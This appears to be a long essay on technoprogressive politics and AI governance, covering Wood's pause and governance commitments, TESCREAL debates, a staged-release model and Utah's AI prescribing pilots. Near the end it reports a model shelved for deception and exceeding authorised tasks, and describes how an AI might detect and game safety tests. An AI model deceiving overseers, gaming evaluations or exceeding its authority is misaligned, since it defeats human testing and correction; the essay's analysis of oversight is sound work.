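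Buterin likes markets but does not expect the profit motive alone to produce enough of these things, so he also supports grants and other ways of paying for public goods. Technoprogressives hold similar views on funding, but they differ from him over the state. Hughes wants a strong democratic government, whereas Buterin fears any body powerful enough to control AI for everyone, even a well-meaning one, and prefers tools that let people protect themselves. That approach works better for air filters and encryption than for a basic income, which requires an authority that can collect taxes.

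Even Buterin thought central control might be needed in an emergency. In January 2025 he proposed that, if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approvals would cover every machine or none, so that nobody could switch off only a rival's machines.

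Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, calls his position techno-humanism and set it out in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began publishing in instalments in 2024. He thinks science, technology and industry are good because they make human lives longer, healthier and freer. His position is therefore incompatible with the e/acc view that growth matters for the universe's sake, and like technoprogressives he measures progress by human well-being. Crawford also treats safety as part of progress, since people have worked to make fires, factories and air travel much less dangerous. He calls this attitude "solutionism", but he uses the word differently from Wood, since he expects solutions to take effort and to include laws and institutions.

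Unlike technoprogressives, Crawford does not make fair distribution a condition of progress. He also disagrees with them about who should decide. He trusts inventors and markets within a framework of law, and he has criticized systems in which an agency must approve each activity before it starts. He prefers legal liability where it works. The limits of liability in the asbestos case also apply to his approach, though his case is stronger when harm appears quickly and the company can afford to pay for it.

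### Hughes's 2025 agenda

Hughes gave the fullest technoprogressive answer to the new politics of technology in the IEET essay *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*. He had been working on it with Eli Zupnick, a political consultant, since Trump's re-election.

Hughes proposed a "militant, redistributive social democracy", meaning antitrust cases against monopolies, progressive taxation, and income, education and health care for everyone. He thought social democrats had lost blue-collar workers to the far right by adopting market-friendly policies, and that putting class first would win them back. He also wanted emerging technologies treated as urgent political issues instead of hypothetical ones for later decades. He borrowed from "abundance Democrats" such as the journalist Ezra Klein, who argue that governments lose public confidence when they regulate but fail to build. Hughes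 believed this failure had made voters more willing to support strongmen, and he pointed to China's high-speed railways and electric cars as evidence of what a determined government can do.

The combination has tensions that Hughes partly acknowledged. He expected stronger labour rights to make workers more expensive, which would speed up automation and increase the need for a basic income. He proposed starting with a small income and letting it grow. Unions might accept that if the income arrived before the job losses. The Chinese example is also awkward, since China builds quickly partly because residents and courts have little power to stop it, and Hughes wanted democracies to catch up without taking that power away.

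Hughes considered the European Union's AI regulations "a good start" and wanted trials of public ownership or public utility status for the most powerful models. He argued that billions of people had written the text companies used to build language models, so the public deserved a say in how the models work and a share of the profits. An electricity utility has to serve every customer in its area, at prices limited by a regulator. A similar duty to serve would prevent an AI company from reserving its best model for favoured clients. But the regulator would have to set a fair price for a product whose costs and abilities change every few months, and a company with capped profits would have less reason to improve it.

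A more worrying drawback of public ownership is that any government that owned the most powerful AI model could use it for surveillance and propaganda. Hughes wrote the agenda because he believed that fascists were gaining control of governments. The restrictions of June 2026 show that officials already have considerable power over private models. An independent public trust, with a board that no president can dismiss, would be safer than a ministry. Hughes did not specify the form of ownership, and he asked other writers to debate the proposals.

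### Wood's case for a pause

Technoprogressives disagree about how much of their politics should be about catastrophe. Hughes wrote in the IEET essay that his circle had expected the future to accelerate while trying to resist "millennialist fever dreams". He had already warned, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, that people who expect technology to bring either paradise or doom can become fatalistic and misjudge real risks. But in the 2025 agenda he also listed AI, along with biological and nuclear weapons, as a reason for stronger international institutions.

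Wood went much further that August in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), published on dw2. He had previously thought the main task was to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) as it emerged. His priority was now a worldwide pause on developing any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until people could be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. He thought AI only modestly better than what existed in 2025 could bring abundance for everyone in the meantime.

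Wood put the chance of such a pause at about two-thirds, which he called a ballpark figure. Readers thought it was far too high. One put the chance at 1%, another said a pause was impossible, and a third said some AI organisations were ungovernable. Wood replied that any organisation can be governed if there is enough public or political will, and that powerful companies in both China and the United States had obeyed government controls. Small laboratories would be harder to police, but he thought they were unlikely to have enough computing power to reach a breakthrough first.

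He also compared AI to nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, scientists warned that the smoke from a nuclear war could cause a global winter, and Wood credits this with helping to change the minds of American and Soviet leaders. He wanted campaigners to:

- make the danger of superintelligent AI undeniable;
- identify bottlenecks, such as large clusters of chips and the few companies that can make the most advanced ones;
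- set up independent monitoring and tamper-proof remote shutdown;
- show that people could get the benefits of AI more safely this way;
- begin with simple agreements among a few countries and strengthen them later.

The comparison somewhat supports the idea that fear can produce agreements. But the superpowers were reducing stockpiles of weapons they already had, and they kept thousands of them. Wood was asking governments to give up something that many of them did not yet have and badly wanted. His reply about political will is true but does not help much with the estimate, since the readers doubted that the will would ever exist. The 1% figure looks too low because several heads of AI companies favoured slowing down by September 2026, but two-thirds still looks too high because neither Washington nor Beijing was willing to act.

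The case for campaigning does not depend on the exact chance of a useful pause. A campaign that raised that chance from 1% to 2% might be as worthwhile as one that raised it from 66% to 67%.

Another reader, Bill Trowbridge, asked how anyone could tell better AI from AGI, and predicted that developers would keep improving AI until it became AGI. Wood answered that the distinction was hard but not hopeless, and referred him to *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. Trowbridge's objection has become stronger, because AI that was "modestly" better than the systems of August 2025 would by now be out of date. A treaty would need a fixed limit, for example on computing power or specific dangerous abilities, and its members would have to resist pressure to raise it every year.

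A pause also needs someone to control it. Wood listed "black market" AGI, a loss of trust in governance and stagnation among the risks of a pause, but did not say who would decide that it was safe to resume. Buterin's emergency plan at least requires several bodies to agree, though their members might be no more accountable to voters than the companies they were restraining.

### One ideology or several?

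Other critics thought the differences between these groups mattered less than what they had in common. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, singularitarians expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, rationalists are a community that tries to improve people's reasoning, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

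In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements had overlapping members and a common origin in twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres thought the promise of a future utopia let AI companies excuse present harms, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Torres has also argued that a longtermist could justify almost anything for the sake of trillions of people who do not yet exist.

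Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh replied in June 2023, before the full paper appeared, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They objected that the label worked like a conspiracy theory, because it joined people with very different politics into a single sinister movement, and that it left out the long history of left-wing futurism, to which technoprogressives belong. They wanted the left to offer its own vision of a high-tech future instead of treating the subject as the property of billionaires.

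Brennan takes a middle view, that a single word for these ideas is useful but can mislead. Andreessen thinks delaying AI will kill people, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks continuing will kill everyone, but both assume that AI will transform the world soon and that minds descended from ours could spread to the stars. An outsider can learn from a word for these shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant could learn from the term "liberal democracy" what Republicans and Democrats agree on. But it is a mistake to infer that anyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts the others, since many effective altruists who worry about AI are not transhumanists.

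American politics in 2026 supports Brennan and Hughes on this. A government with accelerationist policies treats effective altruists as its enemies, which no one could have predicted just from knowing that both groups talked about superintelligence. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Wood on that question than Andreessen is.

Technoprogressives would need a better reply to Gebru and Torres's charge of eugenics than a list of left-wing futurists. An idea's origins do not determine whether it is right, and the World Transhumanist Association did reject racial supremacy in 2002. Technoprogressives also support leaving the choice to parents, whereas the worst eugenicists used force. But if Laurent Alexandre was right that parents will feel compelled to select embryos for intelligence once others do, their choice would not be free even if no law required it.

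Gebru and Torres also argued, without relying on history, that nobody can show a system meant to do anything is safe for all its uses. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, but such a system has no complete list of uses to test. They recommended building narrow systems for specified tasks instead. Developers of general models now test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, which reduces the problem but leaves the dangers nobody has thought of. The EU-style regulation that Hughes favours would also have to deal with those unforeseen dangers.

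## The commitments drafted in 2026

By early 2026 technoprogressives had a declaration of aims, Wood's rules for developers and Hughes's policy agenda, but no common standard for judging the institutions that would carry them out. On 25 July Wood proposed one in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, published on dw2 and based on his earlier essay *Building a Spiral of Trust for Emerging Technologies*. He thought that politicians, experts, markets and strongmen had all lost credibility as candidates to govern, so people should settle what they would require of anyone who did.

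Twenty-eight commitments follow the two premises about technology and society: seven on moral standing, eight on knowledge and thirteen on power and risk. Wood offers them as a design checklist and says they are neither legislation nor a complete political programme. Someone designing an AI inspectorate could use the list to ask whether inspectors may own shares in the companies they inspect, who can appeal against their decisions and who pays their salaries. The list has no pass mark, so two people could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the inspectorate was good enough.

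The commitments omit both the worldwide pause on AGI that Wood had made his priority in August 2025 and the rule from his Singularity Principles that developers must stop if they cannot meet the required standard. Wood hoped that people with opposed political instincts would adopt the list, and a call for a pause would probably have put many of them off. But leaving it out makes the list less useful to someone deciding whether a particular AI project should continue.

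### What the July list asks for

The commitments on moral standing are meant to stop decision-makers from treating a large total benefit as enough to justify a decision. Decision-makers would also have to identify which groups bear the risks, and should not concentrate severe harm on people who lack the power to object. In Memphis, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industrial pollution. Under Wood's commitment, the company and the city should have worked out who would breathe the exhaust before the turbines started.

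The most unusual commitment in this group is that anyone who wants to go on living should have protection from involuntary death, including treatments for aging, "as far as reasonably achievable". It comes from the movement's transhumanist side, and few political charters contain anything like it. The qualification leaves open whether health services are right to refuse some life-extending drugs, as they already do, because the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

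The commitments on knowledge would let outsiders check what decision-makers claim. Under the most demanding one, institutions would state their expectations in advance, compare them with what happens and investigate any gap. Suppose a regulator approves a drone delivery service and predicts two accidents in the first year. Even if the forecast were right, the chance of four or more accidents would be about one in seven, so four could easily be bad luck. The chance of six or more would be only about one in sixty, so the regulator would need to explain the gap. Without a published forecast, it could call either number acceptable. The method works poorly for catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to build a record of predicting them.

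Wood also wants influential people to disclose their interests. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argued that rejuvenating middle-aged mice would make AI safer, since some people want superintelligence quickly only because they have despaired of curing aging any other way. He disclosed in the post that he is executive director of the foundation that runs the mouse experiments.

The 2014 declaration did not specify who would restrain the regulators, and Wood filled that gap with the commitments on power. He assumes that states, armies, companies and wealthy individuals will all resist even reasonable limits. Governance therefore needs countervailing power, organised power that can make a strong actor accept limits it would rather refuse. A law that lets inspectors into an AI laboratory achieves little if the company can persuade the legislature to cut the inspectors' budget.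 Most of the other commitments in this group concern caution, correction and keeping a variety of institutions.

### What changed in September

Wood published a rewritten version, *The vital foundation*, on dw2 on 17 September. He called it his third attempt and said feedback on the earlier ones had led to significant improvements, but he did not say whose feedback had led to which change.

The new version has 30 commitments in four groups. Purpose and Evidence correspond to the July groups on moral standing and knowledge. Wood divided the long group on power and risk into Governance, which covers who may exercise power and who can check them, and Caution, which covers how to act when a decision might do serious or irreversible harm. The division is useful because whether a government is elected doesn't determine how careful it is. He added commitments on failures of incentives, on the cost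 of inaction and on designing for safety from the start. He also merged July's commitment against irreversible concentrations of power into one about evidence of safety. That seems unwise, because a company could prove that its AI system was safe and still gain power that nobody could take away.

Wood also gave a new argument for starting with ethics. Selectively accelerating good technologies requires governance, since most technologies can also do harm. Governance needs strong institutions, which seldom reform without pressure from a movement. Movements need a story to hold them together, and stories can turn into fanaticism unless ethical principles limit them. But ethical principles also need movements and institutions to enforce them, so the dependence is circular. Wood accepts that all these factors influence one another and that ethical agreement is no substitute for power. His argument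 gives a good reason to include ethical commitments in a political programme, but little reason to think they must come first.

Several commitments changed too. In July, Wood said that no group should be expendable, which a determined group could have read as a right to block anything that hurt it. In September he added that harmed groups have no "automatic veto". Suppose driverless lorries would prevent 2,000 road deaths a year but put 500,000 drivers out of work. Under the September wording, decision-makers would weigh how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether compensation is possible and what everyone else would lose from a delay. The drivers could demand a hearing and compensation, but they could not stop the lorries by themselves. Wood wanted to keep concentrated interests from blocking changes with much larger and more widely shared benefits. Hughes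 had complained about similar obstruction of American housing and railways.

The same redraft weakened the protection for people without political power. The July text said decisions "should not systematically concentrate severe harms" on them, while the September text calls only for "particular attention" when that happens. A planner who noted the harm to Boxtown and went ahead would have broken the July commitment but might satisfy the September one.

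Wood also clarified what people should do about disinformation. The July version told them to reduce their trust in sources that repeatedly deceive, and protected honest mistakes and good-faith disagreement. In September he added that no government, expert community or majority is an infallible judge of truth, and that trusting a source less is different from suppressing what it publishes. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing posts claiming that people had made the Covid-19 virus, and it reversed the policy that May. Under the September commitment, the company could have warned readers about an unreliable source, but deleting the posts would have been much harder to justify. The commitment is less clear about whether a platform may show a distrusted source to fewer people. Wood's partial answer is that communities should have a real say in how moderation works, with open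 procedures and a right of appeal.

Two other changes help scientists and patients. In July, Wood wanted people to ask what a technology was for before asking whether it could be built. That rule would have suited the laser poorly, since its early developers joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. The September version leaves room for exploration and calls for harder questions as a technology approaches wide use. It also calls for benefits to spread "promptly" as well as broadly. Effective combination treatment for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed it still had none in 2005.

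The redraft dropped one of the July list's most basic statements, that every person's fundamental interests deserve equal consideration. Its replacement extends moral concern to any being that can suffer, potentially including an AI system. Wood still mentions equal standing elsewhere, so the omission was probably an oversight, but a proposed ethical foundation should state human equality outright.

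### How AI could weaken accountable government

In both versions, Wood warns that AI could undermine democratic government without anyone breaking a law or cancelling an election. Governments depend on tax revenue and independent experts. Citizens can hold governments to account partly because employers and the state need their work and taxes. If AI did most of that work, ordinary people would lose much of their bargaining power, while its owners would gain the means to resist new taxes and rules. Wood concludes that governments should build replacements for these supports while they still have the authority and money.

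Wood had put the argument more starkly in December 2025, in a set of bullet points called *The Oligarch Control Problem*. Once AI can do almost every job better than a person, he argued, most people will have no economic value and will depend on a few owners. Even owners who are not wicked might put their own security ahead of sharing the wealth, for fear of being attacked or displaced by one another. London Futurists has discussed the same prospect, which it calls the "Economic Singularity", in several podcast episodes.

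The loss of tax revenue may be the easier part to fix. Suppose workers in a country earn 60 units of income and owners earn 40, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. It collects 18 + 8 = 26 units. If workers' income falls to 40 and owners' income rises to 60, it collects 12 + 12 = 24, a loss that modest economic growth would make up. But if the owners also move half their profits abroad, out of the government's reach, it collects only 18, so the greater danger is that a government becomes unable to tax the people who have the money.

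Bargaining power would be harder to replace, because workers whose jobs machines can do cannot apply pressure by striking. In 1893 a general strike pushed the Belgian parliament into giving the vote to all men over 25, although richer and better-educated men received extra votes.

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, because most of them do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Votes can therefore protect people without economic power as long as rulers respect elections. Wood worries that rulers might stop doing so if they no longer needed most of the population.

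Oil states are the closest real comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from a resource that takes few workers to extract. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine drew the parallel in a 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and in 2011 found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. The evidence is too mixed to show that democracies will decay when they stop depending on their workers, but Norway's experience fits Wood's advice to build strong institutions before the money arrives.

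### The warning signs

If the window for reform is closing, there should be evidence of it, and Wood wanted his urgency to rest on more than intuition. His July list on dw2 proposes watching for:

- a lasting fall in entry-level hiring in occupations that AI can affect most;
- output or profits growing without matching growth in jobs and total pay;
- a falling share of national income for workers, and weaker bargaining power;
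- growing difficulty in taxing those who gain most from new technology;
- more concentrated ownership, computing power, data, research capacity or political influence;
- fewer regulatory staff and independent experts, or less public confidence;
- public institutions that increasingly rely on money from those they are supposed to govern.

The evidence on entry-level hiring supports him so far. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied American payroll records up to mid-2025. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain some of the fall. A few years of data also cannot show whether young people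 will find other ways into these careers.

Workers' share of income is falling too, but AI cannot be the main reason. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share for American businesses outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share had been above 60% in 2000, and most of the decline came before companies used generative AI. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms, among other things. AI may now be adding to the decline, but this indicator would have shown a decline for twenty years without it.

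Political influence is harder to measure. A few wealthy donors supplied much of the AI industry's campaign money in the 2026 American elections but seem to have got less for it than they had hoped, so spending alone is a poor measure of influence. Changes in law or in the enforcement of existing rules would be better evidence.

Wood set no thresholds for any of these indicators, although he wanted researchers to develop them. Until they do, almost any result is compatible with his claim that time is short. A testable forecast might be that workers' share of income will fall by at least three percentage points in most rich countries between 2026 and 2031. But five years is a long time to wait for the answer if he is right, and some of his remedies would be worth adopting even if he is wrong.

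### The remedies

The July post offers five kinds of remedy. Wood does not claim that any of them would be enough, and he asks readers to test each for durability, fairness, timing and resistance to capture.

One is to spread the ownership of capital through sovereign wealth funds, grants of capital to every citizen or public stakes in AI infrastructure. Citizens would then receive part of the profits even if nobody needed their labour. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $2.7 trillion. At a return of 4%, that would take a fund of about $68 trillion, roughly the value of the entire American stock market at the end of 2025. A fund a tenth of that size could pay each adult $1,000 a year, which would help but would not replace a wage.

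Wood prefers dividends based on ownership to welfare that politicians can withdraw. Alaska's experience suggests that the difference can be small. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the normal budget process. Accounts that each citizen legally owns would be harder for politicians to take, but some people would sell their shares early and have nothing left.

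Wood also recommends "predistribution", which means shaping ownership and bargaining rights before the profits arrive instead of taxing them afterwards. If a government takes 5% of a company worth $1 billion in return for cheap land or electricity, and the company grows to be worth $1 trillion, the public has a stake worth $50 billion without having to win a political fight with the company once it is at its most powerful. The United States took almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so the idea is feasible. But a government that shares in a company's profits may be tempted to protect it from competitors and safety rules.

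He suggests new tax bases, including monopoly profits, land, capital gains and the use of scarce computing power. Land is the safest of these because nobody can move it abroad. A tax on computing would push companies to put their data centres elsewhere unless other countries adopted it too.

His proposals for new organisations vary in strength. A union of people who withhold their personal data would have little leverage over companies that have already collected it. Governments that control a bottleneck have much more leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

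The final proposal is to protect the budgets of regulators, research bodies and public-interest media, for example with endowments or levies set by law. Levies on industry raise a problem for Wood, who counts public institutions' dependence on the companies they govern as a warning sign. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from industry fees and renegotiates many of them with the companies every five years. A levy fixed by law, which companies could not negotiate, would be safer. But no budget is entirely safe from politicians. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve to spare it yearly budget fights. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, and the bureau's acting director declined to request any money for one quarter.

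Wood's commitments require a proposal for new institutions to specify who will act, where the money will come from and what will overcome resistance, but his list of remedies mostly omits these details. The September post keeps the requirement but leaves out both the warning signs and the remedies, so a reader who sees only the newer version learns that Wood is alarmed but misses most of his practical suggestions.

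### The London conference

Two days after the September post, technoprogressives met at London South Bank University for The Technoprogressive Opportunity. The IEET had invited people to help "chart a global technoprogressive policy agenda". In an early notice, London Futurists suggested themes including the Technoprogressive Declaration twelve years on, what progressive politics would look like without a working class, and whether the movement needed a different name.

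London Futurists published a programme of 20 speakers, a more varied group than the transhumanists who had dominated the Paris meeting. Hughes spoke on strengthening the technoprogressive current, and Roux on whether to change human nature or human institutions. The journalist Paul Mason and the economist Steve Keen represented critics of capitalism. The schedule also included talks by Mark Robinson, of an AI governance programme at Oxford, on a future international AI agency; by Indy Johar on "the corrigible state"; and by Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK on becoming an activist against extinction risk. Aubrey de Grey, the chief scientist of the longevity foundation that Wood directs, closed the second day.

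The conference was better suited to meeting possible allies than to agreeing on an agenda. Its two-day programme gave the audience half an hour to discuss which policies to prioritise, and no talk title mentioned the new commitments. Speaking there did not commit anyone to Wood's list.

Some American politicians favour similar remedies. The show notes of the Technoprogressive Hub Podcast list Jason Poulos, a candidate for the Massachusetts legislature, alongside Khanna and Bores, and mention Bores's proposed "AI Dividend". They also describe OpenAI as a supporter of universal basic income. The notes link to an April Axios report on the dividend, published three months before Wood's list, so Bores cannot have taken the idea from that list.

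In July, Wood asked readers which commitment they most disagreed with, which was too vague and which they would remove. In September, he was still looking for collaborators to build assessment tools, run small pilot projects and publish what failed as well as what worked.

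## How caution and corrigibility would work

An assessment tool of the kind Wood hopes to build would have to turn his commitments on caution into advice about a particular technology. Four rules from the September list on dw2 bear most directly on whether to release something:

- Caution should rise with the scale, irreversibility and uncertainty of the possible harm.
- Where uncertainty is substantial and a mistake could be serious, decision-makers should prefer steps that they can monitor, halt or reverse.
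- If a technology could plausibly do irreversible harm to a whole civilisation, ordinary product testing is not enough. Developers need stronger evidence of safety, and should build safety in at the design stage.
- No system should acquire effectively irreversible authority over humanity, however intelligent or efficient it is.

Wood says these principles are not an algorithm. People who apply them should weigh them together, explain which ones they gave more weight and leave the decision open to challenge. This leaves so much to judgement that two careful people could apply the same principles to the same technology and disagree.

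The rule about irreversible authority applies even to a system that seems harmless, and people could break it without deciding to. If an AI system ran a country's electricity grid for twenty years while the engineers who knew how to run it retired, the government could still legally switch the system off, but doing so would black out the country. Wood wants the rule to hold "at least until much stronger foundations of trust and control exist". He does not say who would decide when those foundations exist.

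### A model of staged release

A simple model helps to show when reversible steps are worth their cost. Let B be the benefit of a new technology, p the probability that it causes some harm, and H the size of that harm in the same units. On average, releasing it to everyone at once is worth

B − pH.

In a staged release, a few people use the technology first, and others get it only if nothing goes wrong. The delay costs d, but correction prevents a share c of the harm, so staging is worth

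B − d − p(1 − c)H.

A ban has a value of 0. Staged release is better than immediate release when the harm that correction is expected to prevent, pcH, is greater than the loss from delay, d.

Here are the results for B = 100, d = 10 and p = 0.05, first for a moderate harm that people can mostly correct and then for a very large one that they cannot correct at all:

| Option | H = 1,000, c = 0.8 | H = 10,000, c = 0 |
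|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 50 | −400 |
| Staged release | 80 | −410 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

With the moderate harm, staging gives up 10 units of benefit and prevents an expected 40 units of harm. With the very large harm, staging only postpones the disaster and still gives up some of the benefit. Release would be worthwhile only if p were below 1%, and watching the first users can't establish that, because by the time anything went wrong it would be too late. The rule on catastrophic risks therefore requires evidence before release.

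Partial correction may not be enough either. If H is 10,000 and correction prevents 80% of the harm, staging is still worth −10. Staging beats a ban only if correction prevents more than 82% of the harm.

The model leaves out a good deal. It has only one possible harm, whose size and probability everyone knows. A unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it, which leaves out Wood's commitment that no group should be expendable. The model also assumes that people keep the whole benefit after a correction, although withdrawing a dangerous product usually ends its benefits too. If the full benefit were lost in all of the 5% of cases that go wrong, staging in the first example would be worth 75 instead of 80. Valuing a ban at zero is fair only if B includes all the illness and poverty that the technology would relieve. The model also has only one developer, and caution by one company achieves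 much less if a rival is about to release the same thing.

### Evidence before release

Biology provides the clearest example of design-stage evidence. In 2015 two American teams redesigned *E. coli* bacteria so that they could not survive without an amino acid that does not occur in nature. One team tested about 100 billion of the cells without the amino acid and found none that could survive. Before anyone took the bacteria outside the laboratory, a regulator would have a reason to expect them to die there.

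AI developers have little comparable for general-purpose models. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins cannot send emails, so its design limits the harm it can do. But developers learn much of what a large language model will do by testing it after training. In July, on dw2, Wood called for clear evidence of safety at the design phase "rather than after a test phase" for technologies that might escape during a test, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. Read strictly, this would forbid training any model that might be dangerous enough to escape. In the more practical September version, designers should build in safety "as far as possible" and then submit to independent testing.

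Tests can lower p, though by less than people might expect. Suppose the harm is again very large, the system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and safe systems always pass a test that dangerous ones fail 80% of the time. A system that passes still has about a 1.04% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it is worth −4. If it also passes a second, independent test that is equally good, the chance falls to about 0.2% and release is worth 79.

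The value of a second test therefore depends largely on whether it is independent of the first. If an AI system can detect when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, it can behave well in both tests, and passing the second adds almost no evidence. Independent testing would then need to include methods that do not rely on the system's behaviour, such as examining its internal workings.

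### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health, and the app chooses from a short list of approved treatments. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

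Oversight loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients in the second stage, the app prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors check a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third.)

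Utah's reasoning is very close to Wood's, although there is no sign that the state took it from him. The more harm a wrong answer from an AI could do, and "the harder that harm is to undo", the less willing the office is to test that use. It has kept controlled drugs and emergency care out of the pilots. It says nothing is excluded forever, but riskier uses need more evidence.

Acne suits staged release well. The usual harm from the wrong cream is irritated skin, which heals when the patient stops using it, so H is small and c is high. Delay also does little harm, because Americans have been able to buy one effective acne gel, adapalene, without a prescription since 2016.

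The tests for moving to the next stage differ in how well they detect problems. An app that doctors would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases, so the agreement test would probably stop it. The rule about adverse events is much weaker. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 patients. That chance of missing the harm is tolerable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs.

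Agreement also shows only that the app prescribes as doctors do. Heavy use of the antibiotic clindamycin, one of the approved treatments, can lead to resistant bacteria. If the app and the doctors both overprescribed it, they would still agree while resistance, which is harder to reverse than a rash, became more common.

Results from an earlier pilot need the same care. Since January 2026 Utah has let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, with doctors checking each renewal at first. Human Progress reports that in the first review the AI recommended a refill in 72% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97% of those recommendations. That figure may overstate how often a single doctor would agree. If the two doctors judged independently, each would have to agree only 83% of the time for at least one to agree in 97% of cases. Doctors'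 judgements overlap, so the real figure was probably higher than 83%. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. An unnecessary referral is a less serious mistake than a wrong refill, but it still takes up a patient's time.

Some doctors want a stricter standard. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but think it should meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, who spend years in education and training before they get a licence. The pilot already resembles medical training in one respect, since junior doctors treat real patients under supervision that loosens as they improve. But their supervision lasts for years, and Nolla's first two stages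 could be over in twelve weeks. An app can handle more patients in that time than a junior doctor can, which makes up for some of the difference but does not help detect harms that take years to appear.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

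Faults like these raise p, because a system that exceeds its authority is more likely to do damage. They also lower c, because people correct a system based on the behaviour they can see, and a deceptive system hides some of it. If p rose to 20% and c fell to 0.1, with the moderate harm of 1,000 units, immediate release would be worth −100 and staged release −90. Holding the AI model back would then be the best choice, even though the harm was not catastrophic. The delay was also short, since customers got a newer model within about two months of the decision.

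Wood's rule about design is harder to apply. OpenAI ran its alignment tests after training the model, by which point a model able to escape would already have had the chance. There is no sign in the public reports that GPT-6.1 could have caused irreversible harm to civilisation, so shelving it was probably consistent with his rules. With a much more capable model, training first and testing afterwards would break them.

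### What four rules would advise

The accelerationist, proactionary, strong precautionary and technoprogressive positions lead to different advice in these cases. The entries below are inferences from each position, not advice its supporters have given.

| Rule | Nolla's app in Utah | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Let the app prescribe now, and let patients and competitors judge it. | Release it and fix the faults in use. The company may choose to wait, but no government should make it. |
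| Proactionary | Allow it unless critics show harm that is both significantly probable and severe. Publish the results and revisit the decision. | Count the failed tests as evidence. Delay only if the likely harm outweighs the benefits lost. |
| Strong precautionary | Allow no unsupervised prescribing until the company proves the app safe. Consider alternatives, such as cheaper visits to doctors. | Hold it back until OpenAI proves it safe, and require the same of its successor. |
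| Technoprogressive | Begin with full review, loosen it as evidence accumulates, restore it after a serious failure and keep the price low. | Hold it back, let outsiders check the tests and find out whether a different design would have avoided the faults. |

In Utah, proactionary and technoprogressive regulators could run almost the same pilot, but they would respond differently to ambiguous results. The proactionary regulator would let the app continue because its critics had not proved harm, while the technoprogressive one would keep it under full review. Supporters of strong precaution could accept the first stage, in which two doctors approve everything, but 95% agreement would not convince them that the second stage was safe.

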